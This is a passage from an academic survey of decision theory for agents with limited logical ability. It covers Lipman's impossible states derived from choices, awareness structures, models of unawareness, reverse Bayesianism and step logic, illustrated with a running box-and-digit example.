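The agent would also need a reason to stick to its plan. Suppose it commits to taking the box unseen because it faces the host of the fourth test, who punishes computing. Later the agent starts to think about square roots, and a different row of the table applies. Under Elga and Rayo's rule, the agent should then do what is best by that row, and the rule gives it no reason to keep to a policy that was best by an earlier row.

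## Impossible states read off from an agent's choices

A modeller who writes out impossible worlds by hand has to decide which ones to include, and logic gives little guidance. Lipman (1993), in *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*, noted that there were many logics for imperfect reasoners and that none was obviously the right one. He proposed deriving the worlds from the agent's choices, as Savage had done with utilities and credences. Savage showed that if an agent's choices obey certain axioms, there are utilities and credences under which every choice maximises expected utility. The 1999 paper that supplied the digit case extends this approach by deriving the states from choices as well.

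Lipman has three objections to the simpler approach of keeping Savage's theory and allowing inconsistent states. One is that an agent whose reasoning is supposed to be limited would have far too much to compare. Savage's agent ranks every *act*, meaning every function from states to outcomes. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks each could have any value, Lipman counts at least 100,000 states, although only one is truly possible. An act is then a list of 100,000 sums of money instead of a single sum, and the agent has to rank all such lists.

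He also sees no justification for the stranger states. Suppose the blackboard says that the box holds f(1) dollars, where f(x) = 200x. To model an agent who understands multiplication but misses that f(1) is 200, we need a state where 200 times 1 is not 200. We can't describe such a state consistently, as we can a state where it is dry, even on a rainy day.

Perhaps the most important objection, in Lipman's view, concerns learning. Savage requires an agent to have sensible preferences conditional on any event, and some of the new events would be nonsense. For example, an agent choosing between three envelopes would need sensible preferences on learning that envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a.

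### Building the states

Lipman avoids all three problems by asking the agent only about consistent things. The agent ranks ordinary acts after receiving ordinary messages, and the theorist adds impossible states afterwards to account for the rankings. The model starts with:

- a set Φ of pieces of information, such as sentences;
- the consistent subsets of Φ, called *information sets*, any of which the agent might learn;
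- a finite set S of possible states, which are the largest consistent subsets;
- acts, which assign a sum of money to each state in S;
- a separate preference relation over acts for each information set.

Suppose a coin has landed out of sight. An agent can take a sure $80 or a bet that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails. Before choosing, it may get a note reading "heads", one reading "tails", or the riddle "heads if 8,051 is composite, tails if it is prime". Since 8,051 is 83 × 97, the riddle is logically equivalent to "heads". But an agent that has not factored the number may well take the bet after "heads" and the $80 after the riddle.

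Expected utility over S does not allow this, because both notes leave only the heads state, where the bet pays $100. Lipman attributes the problem to treating a message as only the set of consistent states it leaves open. He therefore looks for the equivalences the agent recognises. Two information sets I and I′ are *recognised equivalent*, written I ≈ I′, if they are logically equivalent and the agent has the same preferences after either. "Heads" and the riddle are not recognised equivalent, but "heads" alone and "heads" together with the riddle are, because an agent that knows the coin landed heads bets the same way with or without the riddle.

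From these equivalences Lipman defines an ordering, "at least as informative as":

I ⊒ I′ if and only if I ≈ I′ or I ≈ I ∪ I′

The second condition means that adding I′ to I makes no difference to the agent. So "heads" is strictly more informative than the riddle.

The theorist looks for a larger set of states S⁺ that includes S. Let S⁺(I) be the states in S⁺ where everything in I is true. S⁺ must satisfy S⁺(I) = S⁺(I′) exactly when I ≈ I′. Lipman's first theorem is that this is equivalent to requiring S⁺(I) ⊆ S⁺(I′) exactly when I ⊒ I′, so a more informative message leaves fewer states open.

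For the coin, it is enough to add one impossible state, where the riddle is true and the coin landed tails. We can put a weight of 1/2 on heads, 1/4 on ordinary tails and 1/4 on the impossible state, and give each option the same payoff in the impossible state as on ordinary tails.

| What the agent learns | States left open | Value of the bet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | $50 | $80 |
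| "Heads" | Heads | $100 | Bet |
| The riddle | Heads, impossible state | About $67 | $80 |
| "Tails" | Ordinary tails, impossible state | $0 | $80 |

### When the construction works

Theorem 2 gives the condition for a suitable S⁺ to exist. In words, the agent's sense of what is informative must be transitive, and a message must be as informative as a set of facts exactly when it is as informative as each fact in the set. In symbols, S⁺ exists if and only if

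1. I ⊒ I′ and I′ ⊒ I″ imply I ⊒ I″;
2. I ⊒ I′ if and only if I ⊒ {φ} for every φ in I′.

Lipman calls preferences that meet both conditions *consistent*. Perfect logicians meet them, and so do agents that recognise no equivalences at all.

Theorem 3 brings in utilities and probabilities. Preferences have an *extended expected utility* representation if there are a set S⁺ of this kind, a probability μ on it, a utility function u, and a way of extending each act f to an act f⁺ that also has payoffs in the impossible states, such that

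the agent prefers f to g given I if and only if Σ μ(s) · u(f⁺(s)) > Σ μ(s) · u(g⁺(s)), summing over the states s in S⁺(I).

This must hold for every I except those after which the agent is indifferent between all acts. For each I where it must hold, the consistent states that fit I must also have positive weight. Without that requirement, almost any preferences would qualify.

According to the theorem, agents with such a representation have consistent preferences, and after each message a utility function can capture how they rank acts. The converse holds if Φ contains at least one contradiction. It also holds if the agent, once it recognises which state it is in, cares only about the payoff in that state, with a utility function that takes every real value.

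These conditions are weak, so they leave much of the representation undetermined. Lipman's proof gives the same weight to every state with nonzero weight, then adjusts the payoffs in the impossible states until the totals match the agent's preferences. For the coin, this gives a second representation with four equally weighted states. The two that remain after the riddle are heads and an impossible state where the bet pays $33.33 and the sure $80 still pays $80. The bet is again worth about $67, and the agent makes the same choices as before.

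But the agent's credence in heads after the riddle is now 1/2 instead of 2/3, which changes the value of factoring 8,051. If factoring would tell the agent which state it is in, its value under the first representation is 2/3 × $100 + 1/3 × $80 − $80, or about $13. Under the second, it is 1/2 × $100 + 1/2 × $80 − $80, or $10. An agent that could factor the number for $12 should do so only under the first representation. Lipman acknowledges that his theory doesn't restrict payoffs in impossible states, and suggests looking for restrictions.

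Extra states can also appear when the agent makes no logical mistakes. Lipman's results cover agents who recognise every logical equivalence but whose choices fit no ordinary probabilities. Suppose a ball is either red or black, with unknown odds, and an agent prefers a sure $45 to a $100 bet on red and also to a $100 bet on black. Its credences in red and black would have to add up to less than 0.9, when they should add up to 1. An extra state in which "red or black" is true, but neither "red" nor "black" is, can account for these choices. If that state has weight 0.2 and pays nothing on either bet, red and black can have weight 0.4 each, which makes each bet worth $40. The extra state here reflects a dislike of unknown odds rather than any logical fact the agent has yet to work out.

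### An agent with an hour to think

Lipman points out that transitivity rules out an agent with a fixed amount of time. Let I be the rule for extracting square roots, I′ the working for the square root of 2 up to its 7,000th digit, and I″ its 10,000th digit. Suppose an hour of calculation is enough to get from I to I′, or from I′ to I″, but not from I to I″. We would then expect I ⊒ I′ and I′ ⊒ I″ without I ⊒ I″.

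No set of states can reproduce this. If I′ holds in every state where I holds, and I″ holds in every state where I′ holds, then I″ holds in every state where I holds, so an agent that knew the rule would also know the digit.

Such an agent could technically satisfy the condition. Lipman's definition compares I alone with I and I′ together, and an agent given both might spend its hour continuing from the 7,000th digit. It would then behave differently than with I alone, so I ⊒ I′ would fail and transitivity would survive. But S⁺ would now need a state where the rule holds and part of the working does not, which would represent as uncertain something that an agent with the rule works out every time.

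Models of agents with a limited number of steps therefore tend to start elsewhere. *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking* (Ellis and Spiegler, 2026) takes as given a correct probability distribution and a graph of which variables influence which, and limits how far the agent carries an observation through the graph. Suppose there are three switches, where the second copies the first and the third copies the second, and the agent can take one step from whatever it observes. If it sees the first switch, it knows the position of the second but keeps its original credence about the third, even though it would know the third if it saw the second. Lipman's ordering excludes this pattern.

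The same limit produces the "winner's curse", where the winner of an auction overpays. Ellis and Spiegler's bidder works out its chance of winning with a given bid, but does not infer that if a low bid wins, the rival must also have bid low, and so probably has a low private estimate of the object's value. When agents draw no inferences from things they have not observed, their present beliefs typically differ from the average of the beliefs they would have after learning more. Skyrms's proof that thinking never hurts when it uses no resources relies on the two being equal, so it does not cover these agents.

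Theorem 2's other condition excludes an agent that can work out two facts but does not put them together. Suppose a customer works out from a bank's letter that a fee applies to accounts opened before June, and that their own account dates from May. The customer would see that the fee is due if shown the two facts side by side, but never connects them when reading the letter. The letter is then as informative as each fact but less informative than the pair. This is impossible with states, because the states where both facts hold are just those where the first holds and the second holds. Lipman calls the situation "quite plausible" and accepts its exclusion as a drawback of using states. Elga and Rayo can allow it because their table can keep the two facts in different rows.

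### A description from the outside

The preferences Lipman uses are those the agent has *after* it finishes thinking about a message. The theorist knows how the agent would respond to each message, but Lipman does not assume that the agent can predict this.

Lipman has good reasons to treat his model as a representation of the agent's choices. Models of bounded rationality often assume that agents make the best use of their limited abilities, and critics object that finding the best use is harder than the original problem. The assumption also seems to start a regress of deciding how to decide, which Lipman had addressed in an earlier paper. Neither objection applies to a representation, because nobody claims that the agent performs its calculations. Lipman adds that impossible worlds derived from choices are no more ad hoc than utilities or credences derived the same way.

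These same features make the theory a poor planning tool. On the first of the five tests, the theory has intermediate weights on impossible states, but the agent's choices do not determine them. *Impossible States at Work* instead assigns probabilities to such states directly. The second test requires advance credences about what a computation will return and how long it will take, but Lipman's model does not represent the computation at all. It does not distinguish an agent that factors 8,051 in a second from one that takes a week if both make the same choices.

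The model handles revision better if someone else does the computing. The agent can receive "8,051 is 83 × 97" as an ordinary message and rule out the impossible state. If the agent factors the number itself, though, this changes the preferences it has after receiving the riddle, and the theorist has to derive a new set of states. The model fails the fourth test for a related reason: an agent that cannot foresee its responses to messages has no basis for choosing among them in advance. The states add nothing to the agent's computation because it never has to use them. The observer, however, needs to know the agent's preferences after every possible message, and Lipman doubts that anyone could observe enough of them for a conclusive test.

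He does sketch a way to recover the cost of thinking. An agent should think harder when more is at stake, so its states should become finer as the available options change. In the digit case, computing was worth $10. Multiplying both prizes by four raises that value to $40, and multiplying them by five raises it to $50. If the agent chooses as though it knows the digit at the higher stakes but not at the lower ones, the computation probably costs it between $40 and $50. An observer could infer this cost only after the agent had somehow decided when to think.

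### Choices between descriptions

The digit case fits Lipman's formal model badly because his acts assign payoffs only to consistent states, so the full box is still the same act as a plain $200. An agent that prefers $100 to the box must then prefer $100 to $200 in cash. Lipman suggests attaching payoffs to pieces of information instead, and later authors have developed versions of that idea.

In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) let the agent choose between short programs of the form "if t then a, else b", where t is a sentence that may be true or false. The box becomes "if the digit is x then $0, else $200", which is a different program from "$200". They derive the states from a single preference relation over programs. For agents with limited logical ability, they fix a finite list of sentences and let a state be any assignment of true and false to those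 sentences, even a logically inconsistent one. Their theorems carry over to this case almost unchanged.

This also determines what the box pays in a state where the digit is neither x nor not x, but the amount depends on how the box is described. Under the description above, it pays $200 because "the digit is x" is not true in that state. If the box is instead described as "if the digit is not x then $200, else $0", it pays nothing.

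These programs are already simple policies. For example, the agent can rank "If the printout shows x then take the $100, else take the box" before anything is printed. But a program's payoff in each state is the payoff of the branch it selects, so the setup can't represent a host who rewards or punishes the agent for the program itself, unless the modeller lists each whole policy as a separate basic option. The agent's preferences must also determine what it would do given a printout, but they don't show whether it could produce the printout in time.

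In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2020) use bets that pay a fixed amount if any sentence in a given set is true. An agent perceives that φ implies ψ if adding φ to any set that already contains ψ makes the bet no more attractive. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that 85 percent of subjects ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". Such people would presumably pay to add the first sentence to a bet on the second, which would show that they do not see the implication.

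Piermont and Zuazo-Garin derive states from these bets, assuming only that the agent weakly prefers each bet to itself and that its preferences are transitive. More than one set of states can fit the bets. There is always a largest such set, and there is also a smallest if the agent distinguishes only finitely many classes of sentences. Perceived implication is still transitive, so the agent with an hour to think remains a problem. If a sentence and its negation are both true in a state, an act may have several possible payoffs there, and the agent prefers one option to another only if the lowest value of the first exceeds the highest value of the second. If the box is full with weight 0.8, empty with weight 0.1 and both with weight 0.1, it is worth between $160 and $180. The agent prefers it to $100 but has no preference between it and $170.

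In Piermont and Zuazo-Garin's account, learning can change which statements are true in a state, as well as rule states out. Suppose a subject reads "Linda is a bank teller" as "a bank teller and not a feminist", and then realises that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller too. The subject rules out no states, but "Linda is a bank teller" becomes true in a state where it was not true before. They prove that changes of this general kind, which may also remove states, are exactly those in which the agent keeps every implication it already perceived. An agent deciding whether to think for another hour would also need to know how likely such a realisation is, but their theory does not assign it a probability.

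## Knowledge limited to what an agent is aware of

States derived from choices describe an agent only after someone has learned how it chooses. Another approach keeps the ordinary worlds of the standard model, where every theorem is true, and limits which of those truths the agent can use. In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed that an agent has to be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. They published the full version in 1988.

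An *awareness structure* is the standard model of knowledge with an added *awareness set* A(w) for each world w, which contains the sentences the agent is aware of in w. The agent *implicitly* knows a sentence at w if the sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible at w. It *explicitly* knows the sentence at w if the sentence is also in A(w).

Suppose an agent explicitly knows that it is raining and that if it is raining, the match is off. "The match is off" is then true in every world the agent considers possible. But the agent does not explicitly know that sentence if it is missing from the awareness set, and the same goes for any missing logical truth. The set can contain any sentences, so a modeller can block any form of omniscience by leaving out the right ones. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, suggests that even word order could matter. People who read a list of search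 results often stop before the end, so an awareness set might include "A and B" but not "B and A".

### Having the concept and having worked it out

A sentence might be missing from the set because the agent lacks one of the ideas in it. Schipper describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Most formal work that adopts this reading assumes that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic sentence in it. This assumption doesn't help with the digit case, because the agent understands "the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is x" and is therefore aware of both that sentence and its denial. One of the two is true in every world, so on this assumption the agent explicitly knows which. For the same reason, a student who is aware of p and q already knows Peirce's law.

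Alternatively, a sentence might be missing from the awareness set because the agent has not worked it out. Halpern and Pucella apply this reading to Alice, who does not know whether a number n is prime. If n is prime, a modeller can describe Alice with a single world where n is prime and an awareness set that lacks "n is prime". This gives the correct result that Alice doesn't know n is prime, but only because the sentence is missing from her awareness set. The model has no world where n is composite, so it doesn't represent her as thinking that n might be composite.

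*Awareness* is also an odd word for this. *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* points out that someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic and is trying to find out whether a theorem follows from them is aware of what the theorem says but unsure whether it is true. If explicit belief is just implicit belief plus awareness, nobody can be in this position.

The second reading also needs an account of how sentences get into the set, and simple accounts can bring omniscience back. For example, a program might evaluate a sentence only after evaluating all its parts. If its awareness set contains "if A then B", it then also contains B, so whenever the program knows A and knows that A implies B, it knows B. Lorini and Song (2022) compute awareness from the agent's *belief base*, the sentences it has stored, so the modeller doesn't have to stipulate it. This explains what the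 agent is aware of now, but an agent deciding whether to compute also needs to predict what the computation would add.

### Where awareness and impossible worlds come apart

Halpern and Pucella compare awareness structures with impossible worlds, a list of the sentences the agent knows, and *algorithmic knowledge*, where an agent knows a sentence if the agent's algorithm returns "yes" for it. For any finite set of sentences, all four approaches can represent an agent that knows exactly those sentences, which makes the choice between them seem like a matter of preference.

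For awareness structures, though, the proof relies on an agent that considers no world possible. Every sentence is trivially true in all the worlds such an agent considers, so the agent implicitly knows everything, contradictions included, and its explicit knowledge is just its awareness set. If the agent has to consider at least one world possible, everything it knows must be true in that world, so it cannot know both that it is raining and that it is not. An agent with impossible worlds still can, because one of those worlds may list both sentences.

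This matters for betting because credences need at least one world to attach to. A *probabilistic awareness structure* gets credences by weighting worlds, as the impossible-worlds model does. But its worlds are all ordinary, so Halpern and Pucella find that every law of probability holds:

- the credence in a logical truth is 1;
- the credence in "not A" is 1 minus the credence in A;
- the credences in "A and B" and "A and not B" add up to the credence in A.

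It follows that logically equivalent sentences always have the same credence. For example, an agent with credence 1/2 in heads must also have credence 1/2 in the earlier riddle, "heads if 8,051 is composite, tails if it is prime", whether or not it has factored 8,051. The agent may not know that the two credences are equal, because its awareness set may lack the sentence stating this, but it can never know that they differ.

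Halpern and Pucella see no problem here if the numbers are objective probabilities, since equivalent sentences are equally probable. The problem arises if the numbers are the agent's credences, because awareness structures then represent the effect of limited resources on knowledge but not on probability, whereas impossible worlds can represent both.

### The digit again

With only ordinary worlds, the digit case has the same result as in the standard model. If the box is full, the agent has credence 0 that it is empty, so computing the digit has no value. If "the digit is not x" is missing from the awareness set, the agent doesn't explicitly know that the box is full, but it has the same credences as an agent that does.

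If the agent is forbidden to use credences in sentences it is not aware of, it has no expected utility for the box and cannot compare it with the $100. It could instead use a cautious rule, such as taking the box only if it explicitly knows that the box is full. Running the program would then raise its winnings from $100 to $200. But the agent could not foresee this gain, because it would need a credence about what the program will print, and the only one available is already 0 or 1.

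A modeller could also treat "the digit is x" as a basic sentence that is true in some worlds and false in others. The agent then has an intermediate credence, but only because some of the worlds violate the laws of arithmetic. This is the ten-world model again, with an added awareness set that has no effect on the credence.

Awareness structures are more useful for reasoning about another agent's computation. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. Alice doesn't know or care what algorithm Eve uses. She can assign one weight to the worlds where Eve is aware of the message's content and another to the worlds where Eve is not. If Alice has credence 0.3 that Eve has read the message, she can decide whether changing her plans is worthwhile. An agent could have similar credences about its own future awareness, for instance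 about whether a busy computer will finish a job on time. But finishing the job would only add a sentence to the agent's awareness set. It would not change its credence about the digit, and so would not change its choice.

### Why a single state space leaves no room for unawareness

Economists mostly use the idea instead for possibilities an agent has never thought of, such as a faster algorithm, a lemma that would shorten a proof, or a strategy open to its opponent. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of someone who hires a builder without foreseeing that city regulations forbid the planned driveway. This person doesn't know that they don't know about the regulations, whereas the agent in the digit case knows that it doesn't know the digit.

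An apparently natural way to model unawareness is with an agent that fails to notice its own ignorance. Dekel and colleagues imagine a dog that would bark at a human intruder and a cat that would howl at a canine one. There is a human intruder in state a, a canine intruder in state b, and no intruder in state c, where both animals are quiet. Their agent, Watson, draws the right conclusion from a bark or a howl but infers nothing from silence, so in state c he still considers all three states possible. He therefore doesn't know in state c that a human has intruded. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he considers state a possible, and in state a he would know.

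The model breaks down when applied to Watson's awareness of his own unawareness. He is unaware of a human intruder only in state c, so "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" corresponds to the same set of states as "there was no intruder". He is never unaware of that event, since he always knows that he doesn't know it has happened. He is therefore aware of the possibility that he is unaware of a human intruder, which makes little sense.

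Dekel and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They make three assumptions about an agent that is unaware of an event E:

1. It does not know E, and it does not know that it doesn't know E.
2. It never knows that it is unaware of E in particular.
3. It is unaware of being unaware of E.

Let U(E) be the set of states where the agent is unaware of E, and suppose the true state is one of them. The third assumption implies that the agent is also unaware of U(E), and the first then implies that it does not know that it doesn't know U(E). But the second assumption implies that the agent doesn't know U(E) in any state. So "the agent doesn't know U(E)" is true in every state, yet the agent fails to know it. This is impossible in the standard model, so the agent can never be unaware of anything.

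Dropping the requirement that agents know whatever is true in every state does not solve the problem. An agent that is aware of A surely knows at least that A implies A. If we add this assumption, an agent that is unaware of even one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

Dekel and colleagues trace the result to two features of standard models. Every sentence is either true or false in each state, and two sentences that are true in the same states are always known or unknown together. Fagin and Halpern's structures lack the second feature, because one of the two sentences may be missing from the awareness set. Dekel and colleagues think dropping the first feature is at least as natural. If an agent has never thought of a lawsuit, the states it imagines should not specify whether there is one.

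### State spaces in layers

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) builds this idea into a model with many state spaces, ordered by how much each can describe. Its main example, which Schipper later restated in dollars, concerns a firm worth $100 a share. A lawsuit would lower the value by $20, and an innovation would raise it by $20. The richest space describes both the lawsuit and the innovation. Two poorer spaces describe only one of them each, and the poorest describes neither. Each state in a richer space has a counterpart in every poorer one, formed by deleting the details the poorer space cannot express.

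"There is a lawsuit" is true in some states and false in others, but it is neither true nor false in the space that describes only the innovation. An agent is unaware of the lawsuit when every state it considers possible lies in a space where that sentence has no truth value. Agents modeled this way meet all three of Dekel and colleagues' assumptions, and they also know that A implies A whenever they are aware of A.

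Suppose the firm's owner is aware only of the lawsuit, a buyer is aware only of the innovation, and each gives credence 1/2 to the event they are aware of. The owner values a share at $90 and the buyer values it at $110, so both are happy to trade at $100. Classic results in economics rule out purely speculative trade between rational people who are never certain of anything false. Heifetz and colleagues show that it can happen when the two sides are aware of different things.

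Neither trader reasons badly. Schipper regards this as an advantage of the economists' models, because it separates the effects of unawareness from those of faulty reasoning. But it also limits the models' use for studying computation. Halpern and Pucella note that all the standard economic models of unawareness amount to awareness structures where awareness depends only on basic sentences. An agent in such a model is therefore logically omniscient about everything it can describe.

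### Credences after a discovery

When an agent thinks of something new, it needs credences for it. Conditionalising can't supply them, because it only removes possibilities and a discovery adds one. The agent also didn't have credence 0 in the new possibility before the discovery. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone with credence 0 in an event would bet everything they own against it, whereas someone unaware of the event has no view about its negation either.

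In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) define a state by the consequence of each available action, so two actions with two possible consequences yield four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, the number rises to nine. If it instead discovers a third action, the number rises to eight, because each original state splits in two according to that action's consequence.

Their rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, is that a discovery leaves the ratios between old credences unchanged. If s and t are old states and Cr and Cr′ are the credences before and after the discovery, then

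Cr′(s) / Cr′(t) = Cr(s) / Cr(t)

When a new action splits the old states, the rule applies to the groups of new states that replace them. Karni and Vierø derive this rule from the agent's choices. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility at each level of awareness and that a discovery does not change how it ranks lotteries with known odds. For new consequences, they also assume that the agent's preference between two actions stays the same if the actions differ only in old states. A bet that wins in s and loses in t is then as attractive as before, so the relative weights of s and t must be unchanged.

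These states specify what each action yields but not why, so the box can be full in one state and empty in another even though arithmetic rules one of them out. So we can give the agent its usual credences of 0.9 and 0.1. Now suppose it occurs to the agent that the notes in the box might be counterfeit and worthless.

| Credence in counterfeit notes | Box holds a genuine $200 | Box is empty | Value of the box |
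|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet considered | 0.9 | 0.1 | $180 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.08 | $144 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | $90 |

The ratio of full to empty is nine to one in every row, but the agent should take the box in the second row and the sure $100 in the third. The rule does not determine which to take. Karni and Vierø concede that their theory does not specify the probability of new events, and reply that standard Bayesian theory does not explain where an agent's first credences come from either. That seems fair, but the agent still lacks the number it needs to choose.

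The same gap appears when the agent discovers a computation. Suppose the agent had been choosing between the box and the $100, and then learns that a program could find the digit. "Compute, then choose" is a new action, and each old state splits according to how well that action turns out. Awareness models are best at representing the arrival of such an option. The rule keeps the odds of a full box at nine to one, but it doesn't determine how likely the program is to finish in time, which the second of the five tests requires.

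### Which ratios should survive

The rule's answer can also depend on how the possibilities are described. Before the agent thought of counterfeits, it treated "the box contains notes" and "the box contains a genuine $200" as equivalent, and each was nine times as likely as "the box is empty". Afterwards, the agent cannot keep both ratios unless it gives counterfeits zero credence. If it gives them credence 0.2, keeping the ratio for genuine money makes the box worth $144. Keeping the ratio for notes of any kind leaves the credence in an empty box at 0.1 and in genuine money at 0.7, so the box is worth $140.

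Philosophers disagree about how serious such problems are. Mahtani argues in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* that no plausible restriction on the rule gives the right results, and that we have to look at the attitudes an agent is already disposed to have towards claims it hasn't considered. Roussos (2024) replies in *Awareness revision and belief extension* that the agent first revises its stock of possibilities and only then extends its credences to them, and that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second. de Canson (2024) defends orthodox Bayesianism in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, because she thinks it can treat a discovery as a finer division of possibilities the agent already had. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew applies the standard arguments for conditionalising to discoveries. These arguments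 no longer support a single rule, and he concludes that discoveries constrain credences much less tightly than evidence does.

A discovery can also be evidence. If the agent thinks of counterfeits because it notices a police warning on the box, it also learns something about the host. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) handles this by first expanding the agent's possibilities and then conditionalising in the usual way. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) lets a discovery rule out some of the old states.

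The host might also mention counterfeits to put the agent off. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers a similar worry about a principal, who offers contracts to a partner without knowing the partner's costs and may not have thought of every possible cost. The partner can choose what to reveal. The paper proposes preserving ratios only among the types of partner that the principal cannot rule out after becoming aware of the new types.

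Schipper (2025) also questions whether an agent should trust its old ratios after finding that its picture of the world was incomplete. Suppose the agent is 90% confident in a set of credences that makes p and not-p equally likely, and 10% confident in one that makes p twice as likely as not-p. It acts on whichever set it trusts most. After a discovery, there may be ten ways to extend the first set and only one way to extend the second. If the 90% is divided equally, each extension of the first set gets 9%, less than the second set's 10%, so the agent switches to the second. Its credence in p jumps from 1/2 to 2/3, although it applied the ratio rule at every step. Its credence in p would not change if it averaged over all the sets instead of picking one.

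### Planning for discoveries nobody can describe

An agent may suspect that it is missing something without being able to say what. Fagin and Halpern's original logic cannot express this suspicion, because it can only describe unawareness of particular sentences. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* (2006) adds variables that stand for sentences, so an agent can explicitly know that there is some fact it is unaware of without knowing which. No algorithm can decide validity for every sentence of this enlarged logic. The logic also does not allow an agent to be unsure whether it is missing anything. Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) removes this restriction. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) combines such variables with probabilities.

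To act on the suspicion, the agent needs a credence that it will discover something and a utility for whatever it discovers. Karni and Vierø (2014) derive both from choices, even though the agent cannot describe the consequences it might discover and they may not exist. Suppose an agent with a sure $100 can first spend an hour looking for better options. If it has credence 0.1 that it will find one, and would value it at $180 on average, the search is worth 0.1 × $80, or $8. The agent should search if it values the hour at less than $8. The value of the search resembles the value of a computation, except that the agent has no list of possible results.

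Schipper's 2025 paper illustrates the credences with an urn of coloured balls. The agent has credence 1/2 that the next ball will be red, 1/4 that it will be blue and 1/4 that it will be some new colour. After it draws a green ball, its new credences might be 1/2 for red, 1/4 for blue, 1/16 for green and 3/16 for yet another colour. Red is still twice as likely as blue, and the agent still allows for new colours. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) extends this approach to an agent that keeps meeting new kinds of object. Repeated draws give such an agent some basis for estimating how often new kinds appear. An agent looking for a proof might similarly use its record on earlier problems, if they were similar enough to the current one.

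A policy is harder to write because the agent cannot specify an action for a discovery it cannot describe. The agent can include a general clause, such as "take the $100 if anything unexpected comes up", but this treats all surprises alike. Or it can leave itself free to reconsider, but then it has not fully committed.

*Open-minded updatelessness* distinguishes two ways for a committed agent to respond when it discovers a possibility it had not considered. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its plan, which is consistent but clearly unwise if the plan overlooked something important. An *open-minded* agent revises its starting credences to include the new possibility, then follows the policy that would have been best by those revised credences. For example, if an agent commits to taking the box unseen and then thinks of counterfeits, a closed-minded agent takes the box anyway. An open-minded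 agent also takes it if its revised starting credence in counterfeits is 0.2, but takes the $100 if that credence is 0.5. The ratio rule permits either credence, so a host who wants to keep a full box may only need to mention counterfeits persuasively enough.

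## Knowledge built up by reasoning steps

An awareness set can leave out a sentence that the agent has not worked out, but it does not represent the steps the agent would take to work it out. Two agents can have identical awareness sets even if one will find the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 within a minute and the other never will. To distinguish them, a model has to represent how each agent reasons, including how long the reasoning takes.

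### Stored sentences and incomplete rules

Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, represents a robot by a set of initial beliefs in some internal language and a process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their logical consequences. The process may miss a consequence because it lacks a rule. Suppose a robot stores "if the alarm is set, the light is on" and "the light is off". If its only rule is *modus ponens*, which derives B from A and "if A then B", it never concludes that the alarm is not set.

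A missing inference rule better explains why an agent never works out a fact than why it has not worked it out yet. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, object that Konolige's agents believe everything their rules can derive, so the model ignores the effort of deriving it. The same rules yield the second and the 10,000th digits of the square root of 2, so in Konolige's model a robot with those rules already believes the right value for both. Removing the rules would prevent it from ever finding either digit.

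In 1994 Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi replaced the rules with an arbitrary algorithm, which gives the *algorithmic knowledge* that Halpern and Pucella compare with awareness. The algorithm returns "yes", "no" or "?", and the agent knows a sentence if the algorithm returns "yes" for it. A *sound* algorithm returns "yes" only for sentences that are true in every world the agent considers possible, and "no" only for sentences that are false in at least one of them. Soundness places no condition on "?". Konolige's model is the special case in which the algorithm searches for a derivation.

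Halpern and Pucella apply the idea to computer security. In Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's standard model, an eavesdropper can split a message into parts and decrypt a part if it has the key, but it cannot break a code. If it intercepts a message containing a key and a text encrypted under that key, the algorithm splits the message, decrypts the text and returns "yes" when asked whether the eavesdropper has the original text. Without the key, the algorithm cannot return "yes", even if the encrypted text and the code together determine the original.

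In the 1994 version, the algorithm also receives a description of the agent's current state. If the state includes a clock or unfinished work, the agent can get "?" now and "yes" later. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) describes an earlier proposal by the logician Rohit Parikh, in which the algorithm receives a question and a resource limit. It works up to the limit, then answers or returns "I don't know", and it may store what it has found for later questions.

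### Three steps through a timed model

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compare the usual study of reasoning to watching a tray of theorems, where logicians ask which theorems end up in the tray and ignore when each one arrived. But in *step logic*, the agent has a separate, finite set of beliefs at each moment. It applies all its rules once to its beliefs at time i, and the results and any new observations become its beliefs at time i + 1. The agent also reads a clock at each step and carries most of its old beliefs forward.

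Suppose x is 7 in the digit case and the agent has just run a program to find the digit. At time 1 it observes four sentences: "the program printed 4", "if the program printed 4, the digit is 4", "if the digit is 4, it is not 7" and "if the digit is not 7, the box is full". The agent needs three applications of modus ponens to conclude that the box is full.

| Time | New belief about the digit or the box | What the agent knows it did not know a moment earlier |
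|---|---|---|
| 1 | The four observed sentences | Nothing yet |
| 2 | The digit is 4 | That the digit is 4, that it is not 7, that the box is full |
| 3 | The digit is not 7 | That the digit is not 7, that the box is full |
| 4 | The box is full | That the box is full |

If the offer lapses at time 3, the agent has the printout but does not yet believe that the box is full. In the standard model, it would believe all of this at time 1.

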